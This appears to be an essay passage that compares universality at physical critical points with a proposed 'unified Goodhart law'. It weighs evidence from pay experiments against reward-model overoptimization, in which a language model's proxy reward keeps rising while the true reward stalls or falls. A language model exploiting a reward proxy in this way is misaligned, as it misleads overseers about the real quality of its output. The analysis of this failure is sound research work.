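Near the critical point, a fluid contains patches of liquid, which contain smaller patches of vapour, which contain still smaller patches of liquid. The correlation length is roughly the size of the largest patches. It can reach about a thousandth of a millimetre, thousands of times the distance between molecules. At that scale, the exact forces between neighbouring molecules have little effect on the pattern.

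The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson applied to critical points in 1971, turns this idea into a calculation. One version for the Ising model works as follows.

1. Divide the grid into blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 arrows. Replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of its 27 arrows do.
2. Shrink the picture until the new arrows are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Work out how strongly the new arrows must influence each other for the new grid to behave like the old one.
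4. Repeat.

Each round divides the correlation length by three. Away from the critical temperature, the patches soon disappear. At the critical temperature, the patches have no largest size, so the grid stays critical. Its description settles at a fixed point, which further rounds do not change. Grids with different layouts or different short-range forces reach the same fixed point. Physicists say such systems belong to the same universality class.

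The exponent comes from the behavior near the fixed point. In the three-dimensional Ising class, each round multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 5.72. It also multiplies the imbalance between up and down arrows by about 1.766, because a majority vote exaggerates any imbalance. A system 5.72 times further from its critical temperature therefore has 1.766 times the imbalance, and β = ln 1.766/ln 5.72, or 0.326. Microscopic details shrink with each round, and the most persistent of them falls to about 40 percent of its size each time, so after five rounds about 1 percent is left. The remainder in a real fluid is the correction that misled the earlier experimenters.

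Averaging cannot change the grid's number of dimensions or turn arrows that point only up or down into arrows that can point in any direction. For systems with short-range forces, these two properties, dimension and symmetry, determine the universality class.

This derivation is not a complete proof. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, notes that the third step has no explicit recipe, and Levelt Sengers and colleagues report that scientists were still debating whether anyone had rigorously proved universality. But other methods give the same numbers. The review *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) compares theory, simulation and experiment, and gives a measured exponent of 0.63 ± 0.01 for the correlation length. Simulations of the Ising model give 0.6297.

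### Superfluid helium

The theory also predicts which systems should not match. Below about 2 K, liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. The quantity that appears at this transition behaves like an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane, so it has two components, while the Ising model's has one. Superfluid helium should therefore belong to a different class, named after the XY model. Guenter Ahlers at Bell Labs measured two of helium's exponents.

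| Exponent | Ising class | XY class | Superfluid helium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific heat (heat needed per degree of warming) | 0.110 | −0.007 | −0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Correlation length | 0.630 | 0.669 | 0.67 ± 0.01 |

Both measurements agree with the XY class and differ from the Ising class by at least four times their stated error. The theory also requires the exponents to be the same at every pressure. At first they seemed to vary, but most of the discrepancies disappeared when Ahlers reanalysed the data with the corrections the theory predicts.

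Such an exception can be hard to detect with imprecise data. Batterman's article includes a table of data from 1971 that gives β as 0.35 for fluids and 0.359 for superfluid helium, and he puts both in the same class. But the figure for fluids was too high. The theoretical values for the two classes, 0.325 and 0.346, are so close that only precise data can separate them. The two classes differ more in the specific-heat exponent, so it is a better test.

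Helium-4 also has an ordinary critical point, where its liquid and vapour become identical, and there it falls on the same curve as water and xenon. So the same atoms can belong to two classes, and can share one of those classes with very different atoms.

Physicists therefore showed that fluids and magnets share a mathematical structure, and derived the reason for it. The interactions differ, since molecules attract one another in a fluid, while quantum effects between electrons line up the atoms in a magnet. The exponent is the same in both, but the critical temperature has to be measured for each substance. The magnetic field that controls a magnet also doesn't control a boiling fluid. In the theory, the fluid's counterpart to that field is a quantity related to its pressure. The physicist Leo Kadanoff wrote that within a class "only the names of the variables are changed", but applying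 a result from one system to another requires knowing which variables correspond.

### Does showing that details are irrelevant explain the match?

Philosophers disagree about why a model so simple that it caricatures a real fluid can still explain the fluid's behaviour. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that it can because scientists can show that the details that differ between the systems are irrelevant. The usual view is that the model explains the fluid because the two share certain features. Batterman and Rice think a list of shared features leaves three questions open: why the behaviour requires these features, why the other details don't matter, and why such different systems have the features at all.

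Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, makes three objections to the new account. First, if a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same class, the fluid should explain the model equally well, which no scientist would claim. Second, reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature the systems share, so the new account risks being no different from the old one. Third, an explanation that cites a common feature does not also have to explain why that feature is widespread. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, likewise argues that renormalization group explanations work by identifying common properties.

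*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice. It answers the first objection by saying that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, not use one model to explain one fluid. In response to the second, it grants that reaching the same fixed point may count as a common feature, but argues that citing this feature explains little without an account of how the averaging removes details. Batterman agrees that systems in a class have the same dimension and symmetry, but asks how anyone would know that these are the features that matter.

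Lange seems right that common features are part of the explanation. But Batterman's question is more useful for judging a new claim, because any two systems share many features. Water and superfluid helium are both liquids made of small particles with short-range forces, and a list of such features would have wrongly put them in the same class.

On either view, a defender of the unified Goodhart law needs more than matching curves. Lange's view requires the defender to name the common feature that makes the goal fall. Batterman and Rice's view also requires showing that it makes no difference whether the system is a school or a language model.

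### What the unified Goodhart law has so far

| | Critical points | Unified Goodhart law |
|---|---|---|
| A number that matches | β of 0.321 to 0.328 in three fluids, 0.326 in simulations | No constant compared across the two fields |
| A collapse without a free choice of curve | Eight fluids, rescaled by measured quantities | No agreed quantities for rescaling the axes |
| A derivation | The renormalization group | Only for particular mechanisms |
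| Predicted exceptions | Superfluid helium | Some, in words |

The first two rows are empty partly because the pay experiments did not record a separate goal and because optimization pressure has no common scale. With the failed power-law claims, researchers could at least compare exponents.

The third row is more promising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on choosing by a noisy score depend on the tails of the errors and hardly at all on what the score measures, much as a fluid's critical exponent depends on dimension and symmetry but not on its molecules. The selection argument for the rising half of the reward-model curves is just as general. But both results are about choosing among options by score, so they don't apply to a player whose hands shake. Heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the fall in the 2022 reward-model experiment either.

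For the fourth row, John and colleagues' account implies that a system is an exception if its agents cannot raise the proxy without serving the goal. The Indian games nearly fit this description, so they should not show proxy failure under the law's own conditions, and the fall in their scores needs a different explanation.

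## Testing predictions that separate a common mechanism from several

The unified Goodhart law also makes predictions beyond curve shape, and these test it better than the similarity between two humped curves. Testing them requires first naming the possible mechanisms. The best candidate for a common mechanism is the neglected feature, in which stronger pressure moves effort or resources away from something valuable that the proxy leaves out. The most plausible pair of separate mechanisms is impaired execution in the pay experiments and, in training, a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers inaccurately.

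### Test 1: both lines

If a neglected feature causes the curve in both fields, people's rewarded score should keep rising with pay after the goal has peaked, as the proxy score does in reward-model training. If high pay instead makes people perform worse, the rewarded score itself should fall.

Reward-model experiments record both lines and often show the predicted pattern, but the goal does not always fall while the proxy rises. In *Better Call Reward*, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The proxy was no longer a guide to the goal, but the goal was not getting worse during that stretch. (Accuracy on held-out questions had already dropped by step 45 of 476, so the flat line doesn't mean that training did no harm.)

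In the Indian games, the rewarded score itself fell, as impaired execution predicts, and this result does not pass the test. A school could supply the missing second line by raising the bonus in steps and recording both the marks and a measure of reading that earns no bonus, such as how well pupils explain a story they have never seen.

If both fields passed this test, it would show that both have a Goodhart effect, but not that the effect has the same cause in each. Faulty interviews, overfitting and a neglected library can all make the goal fall while the proxy rises.

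### Test 2: peak shift

A better proxy should move the peak to higher pressure if the fall comes from what the proxy leaves out. In the earlier example, a teacher divides her effort between lessons that raise marks and the school library, and the goal is the product of the two efforts. Suppose a better test also picks up a share s of her library effort, so that a bonus of w for each unit of lessons brings her sw for each unit of library work. Her efforts are then

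- lessons: x = 2 + (4w/3)(1 − s/2)
- library: y = 2 − (4w/3)(1/2 − s)

| Share of library effort in the marks | Bonus at the peak | Goal at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| A quarter | 2.14 | 5.8 |
| Half | No peak | Keeps rising |

By contrast, the player whose hands shake does best at an effort of 5, no matter how well someone measures the result. If impaired execution causes performance to fall in pay experiments, a better measure should not move the peak.

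There is some evidence of a shift for reward models. In the 2022 experiment, larger proxies moved the reinforcement-learning peak outwards. Aouad and colleagues derive a similar prediction for the amount of training data. In their theory, the best KL budget grows with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p were 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the best distance d by about 40 percent, and by more if p were smaller. However, they fitted the peak's height rather than its position, so their fits do not test this prediction.

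It is also unclear what makes one proxy better than another. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data, but found only weak evidence for this. In the later experiment with story-writing models, the judges that were more accurate on a fixed test set led to larger losses after the peak. Experimenters therefore have to decide how to rank the proxies before they see the curves, or they could call whichever proxy has the later peak the better one.

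None of the pay experiments discussed so far compared a good and a poor measure at several levels of pay. A shift in the peak in such an experiment would count against impaired execution, but the two fields could still have different problems with their proxies. For example, reducing the share of faulty interviews from 1 percent to 0.1 percent moves the peak from a score of about 4.3 to about 5.1, although no feature is missing from the score.

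### Test 3: collapse

When Guggenheim rescaled the densities of eight fluids, they fell onto one curve. A similar rescaling here divides the pressure by its value at the peak, giving u, and the goal's gain by its peak height. If both fields follow one universal curve, all the rescaled curves should coincide. If the mechanisms are separate, the curves may still look alike near the peak but should diverge farther from it.

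For best-of-n, putting d = ua/(2b) into the formula d(a − bd) and dividing by the peak height, a²/(4b), gives 2u − u². For reinforcement learning, the gold reward is d(a − b ln d). Its height at the peak is b times the distance there, and the same steps give u(1 − ln u). The constants a and b disappear from both results, so proxies of every size share one curve within each method, as long as the formula fits. The two methods do not share a curve with each other:

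| u | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 2u − u² | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, u(1 − ln u) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

According to the fitted formulas, two ways of optimizing against the same reward model already fail the test. At twice the distance of the peak, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning keeps 61 percent of its peak gain. Some of this disagreement is extrapolated beyond the data. If best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, reaching 1.5 times that distance would take about 3.5 million answers per prompt, and the experiment stopped at 60,000, which reaches about 1.26 times. With a weaker proxy that peaked at d = 1.5, the same 60,000 answers would reach 2.1 times the peak distance.

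A defender of a common mechanism can reply that KL divergence is the wrong axis. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score, and that a small, carefully chosen change can have a large effect. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between the two scores.

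The new axis may help less than the defender hopes. For both methods, the proxy score eventually grows roughly linearly with d. If it were exactly proportional to d, u would be the same on either axis, and the values at u = 2 would still be 0 and 0.61. The curves can coincide only if the proxy score bends differently for the two methods. If it is proportional to d for best-of-n, then for reinforcement learning it would have to be 0.61, 1, 1.33 and 1.62 times its value at the peak at the four distances in the table. Such a bend is possible, because Gao and colleagues saw the proxy scores bend at low KL divergence, and anyone with the original scores could check for it.

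But people who choose the axis after seeing the curves can make almost any two humps coincide by stretching it unevenly. The four figures above were made this way, whereas Guggenheim was not free to choose his axis afterwards.

The Indian results can't be included in this comparison because the experiment had no unpaid group from which to measure the gain and did not locate a peak. Plotting the outcome against the proxy score would give only a straight line, because the rewarded score and the outcome are the same thing. With a logarithmic pay axis, u would depend on the unit of currency. If the peak were at 40 rupees, 400 rupees would be at u = 1.62 with pay in rupees but at 1.28 with pay in paise (hundredths of a rupee).

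A failed collapse is weaker evidence than a successful one. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning have different fitted curves, even though they use the same reward model and the gold reward probably falls for the same reason in both. The neglected feature produces a sharp corner in Neth's example but a smooth parabola in the teacher's. A failed collapse is therefore evidence against a universal curve, but systems with different curves may still have a common mechanism.

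### Test 4: intervention

If researchers change one link in the causal chain, the fall should disappear only where that link causes it. In the examples above, the predictions are:

| Intervention | Neglected feature | Rare faulty scores | Impaired execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the neglected feature as well | Fall disappears | No change | No change |
| Find and correct the faulty scores | No change | Fall disappears | No change |
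| Make the stakes less distracting | No change | No change | Fall shrinks or disappears |

If the two fields share a mechanism, the intervention in the same row should work in both. This test is more informative than the others because different mechanisms respond to different interventions, even when they produce the same curve.

The interventions tried on language models do not yet identify the cause. In the 2022 experiment, a penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping, which would avoid a fall of any origin. Retraining the reward model on fresh answers should be more revealing. If there are k rounds of retraining, each covering an equal part of the distance, and if the constants stay the same from round to round, Gao and colleagues calculate a gold reward of

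d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

This is the original curve stretched k times in both directions, so after four rounds the peak would be four times as far out and four times as high. They expect the formula to break down when k gets too large, and leave finding that limit to later research.

Fresh labels should help if the fall comes from answers unlike those in the training data, because the new labels will cover such answers. They should help much less if labellers keep overlooking the same feature. For example, if labellers can't tell an invented law from a real one, they will reward the invention in every round, and only a fact-check that counts towards the reward would remove the fall.

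Neth discusses a more ambitious proposal by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the features with the largest and smallest effect on the goal per unit of resources, while the other features stay constant. He objects that this requires measuring every feature and the goal itself, and people usually use a proxy because they can't. That is a serious objection in everyday use, but experimenters with a gold model can measure the goal at any time, so the proposal could still help explain why a curve falls.

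For pay, the most relevant result is that the hump in the task-switching experiments appeared only when the cash was visible on the table. Hiding the money did not change what anyone could earn or what the score left out, so the result favours impaired execution as the explanation. It also fits the explanations Ariely and colleagues collect from earlier psychology. High stakes may make people consciously control movements that work better automatically, narrow their attention, or preoccupy them with the money. But the Indian experiments used different games, and hiding the money there might have made no difference.

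### Test 5: predicted absence

For this test, defenders of the law have to say in advance where no fall will occur. Several existing theories can do this.

Suppose teaching skill and the error in the interview score follow a joint normal distribution, so that each is normal and a single covariance describes how they are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that as the bar gets very high, the average skill of those who clear it approaches the bar multiplied by

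(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of skill, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The same ratio gives the expected skill per point at any particular score, so the graph of skill against score is a straight line and can't have a peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, its slope is 0.8 if skill and error are unrelated, 0.68 if c = 0.4 and 1.33 if c = −0.4. With b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and choosing by the score does harm from the first step. (Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this last case by assuming that skill varies more than the error.)

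With other distributions, the tails matter. Maier and colleagues describe how optimization becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. But Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong Goodhart effect shows that a lighter tail can make the fall faster if the error depends on the goal. Predicting that there will be no fall therefore requires measuring both the tails and the dependence. Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that reward-model errors depend on the quality of the answers is reasonable, but it still needs a separate test because they reached it after seeing the fall.

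The neglected-feature account also implies that some neglect is harmless. In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y can add up to at most 5, the goal is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Moving one unit of resources from x to y raises the goal by 1. Starting from 2.5 of each, the goal rises steadily from 7.5 to 10 as x falls to zero. A school for pupils who are just learning their letters might be such a case, if practice for the test teaches them more than the library hour does.

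The Indian games had no unpaid task, so this account can't explain the large fall in performance. A defender of the unified law can exclude these games, but then the law no longer explains the best-known pay experiment in the original comparison. Impaired execution also has a mixed record, since Ariely and colleagues correctly predicted the exception for key-pressing but not the fall in the two memory games.

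### Two reports of the human curve in language models

In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the Yerkes-Dodson curve in language models. Twenty people rated 100 prompts for stressfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then put these prompts before questions from standard benchmarks and compared the models' scores across the ten levels. They report that models, like people, perform best under moderate stress.

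The twenty people did none of the tasks. The human curve shown next to the model's is an illustration of the textbook Yerkes-Dodson law, sourced to a Wikipedia page, rather than a plot of measurements. In one example of the model improving under moderate stress, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 0.04 at level 1 to 2.93 at level 6. These are probably percentages, in which case the model got almost everything wrong at both levels. The prompts also differ in subject, so it is hard to know whether stress or some other part of the wording changed the scores.

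Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a grid where they could gather food, trade, move or attack each other. Each agent had to pay an upkeep in food every turn and died when it ran out. Pasichnyk varied the upkeep and counted the trades, which peaked at a medium level:

| Upkeep | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
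| Trades | 11 | 12 | 12 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| Turns played | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 20 |
| Trades per turn | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Each column is a single game, so the peak of 29 could partly be luck. The last row shows why the count falls after the peak. With an upkeep of 7, the agents traded about twice as often per turn as with an upkeep of 2, but the game ended after 20 turns because nearly all of them had died. Pasichnyk gives the same reason for the decline but still calls the analogy with the Yerkes-Dodson law direct. In the Indian games, every player stayed to the end, so the arena is a good example of a matching hump with a different, known cause.

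Neither study has a goal separate from the measured outcome, so neither can show a Goodhart effect. They also don't run any of the five tests on people and models together.

### A study that could run the tests

One study could test people and a language model with the same proxy. Participants, paid per point, would write short answers to factual questions, see a reward model's score for each one, and revise their answers for a fixed time. Readers paid a flat fee would judge how accurate and useful the answers are, and their judgment would serve as the goal. Engineers would optimize a language model against the same reward model on the same questions, and the same readers would judge its answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

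The working time has to be fixed because people may stop early when pay is high, and their output would then fall for reasons unrelated to trembling hands or a poor proxy. Ariely and colleagues cite a study of New York taxi drivers who went home sooner on days when they earned more per hour, perhaps because they had reached a daily target.

The study needs an unpaid condition and at least five levels of pay, several of them beyond the peak. Three levels are too few even to test whether the curve is a parabola, because a parabola, y = c + ax − bx², has three adjustable constants and can pass exactly through any three points. For example, a parabola through the Indian averages of 35.4, 36.7 and 19.5 percent peaks at about 15 rupees if pay is on a logarithmic axis, but at about 107 rupees if the axis is linear. Both curves fit exactly, so the averages can't be used to rule out either. Five levels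 would leave two points to test the fit.

To test whether the peak shifts, the experiment would use two versions of the reward model, one trained on many more comparisons than the other. For the intervention test, some participants would also earn money for accuracy, as measured by a fact-check. The experiment would also include a task such as copying out text, where the score leaves out almost nothing and the neglected-feature account therefore predicts no fall.

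Each person should work at every level of pay, in random order, so that researchers can examine individual curves as well as the average. Researchers should not just divide each person's results by their best one, because the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true peak. It would be safer to locate the peak with half of the questions and measure the curve with the other half.

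The number of people needed depends on how far beyond the peak the experiment goes. Suppose the location and height of the peak are known, and individual results spread around the average with a standard deviation of half the peak height. To tell one rescaled formula from the other with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference) at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

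7.85 × (0.5/difference)²

people, where the difference is the gap between the two formulas. At u = 1.2 the gap is only 0.02, and the experiment would take about 4,400 people. At u = 1.5 it would take about 98, and at u = 2 about 6. (With so few people, a correction for small samples raises the 6 to about 8.) Very high pay is expensive, but a few people at twice the peak are more informative here than thousands just beyond it.

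These numbers are minimums, because nobody will know the peak exactly. Suppose the true curve is the best-of-n parabola and the researchers place the peak 10 percent too low. The point they label u = 2 is then really u = 1.8, where the parabola's height is 0.36. This is closer to the 0.61 of the reinforcement-learning formula than to the 0 they expected from the parabola, so they would probably choose the wrong formula. Comparing heights near the peak is also impractical, because the curve is so flat there that telling 0.99 from 1 would take almost 20,000 people. Researchers would do better to estimate the peak from the slopes on both sides and account for the uncertainty in that estimate when they compare the formulas.

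### The score so far

| Test | Reward-model training | Pay experiments | Score for a common mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines | The proxy rises while the goal falls, though the goal sometimes levels off | The rewarded score itself fell in India; no separate goal at three or more levels | Against it for the Indian games, otherwise open |
| Peak shift | Larger proxies move the reinforcement-learning peak outwards | No comparison of good and poor measures | Open |
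| Collapse | The fitted formulas for two optimizers differ on the KL axis | Too few levels and no unpaid group | Against a universal curve; open for a shared cause |
| Intervention | Better reward models reduce the fall; no test of a named missing feature | The hump disappeared in one task when the cash was out of sight | Slightly against |
| Predicted absence | Light tails and independent errors imply no fall, but the goal falls in similar experiments | A large fall in games with no unpaid task | Against the neglected feature as the cause in India |
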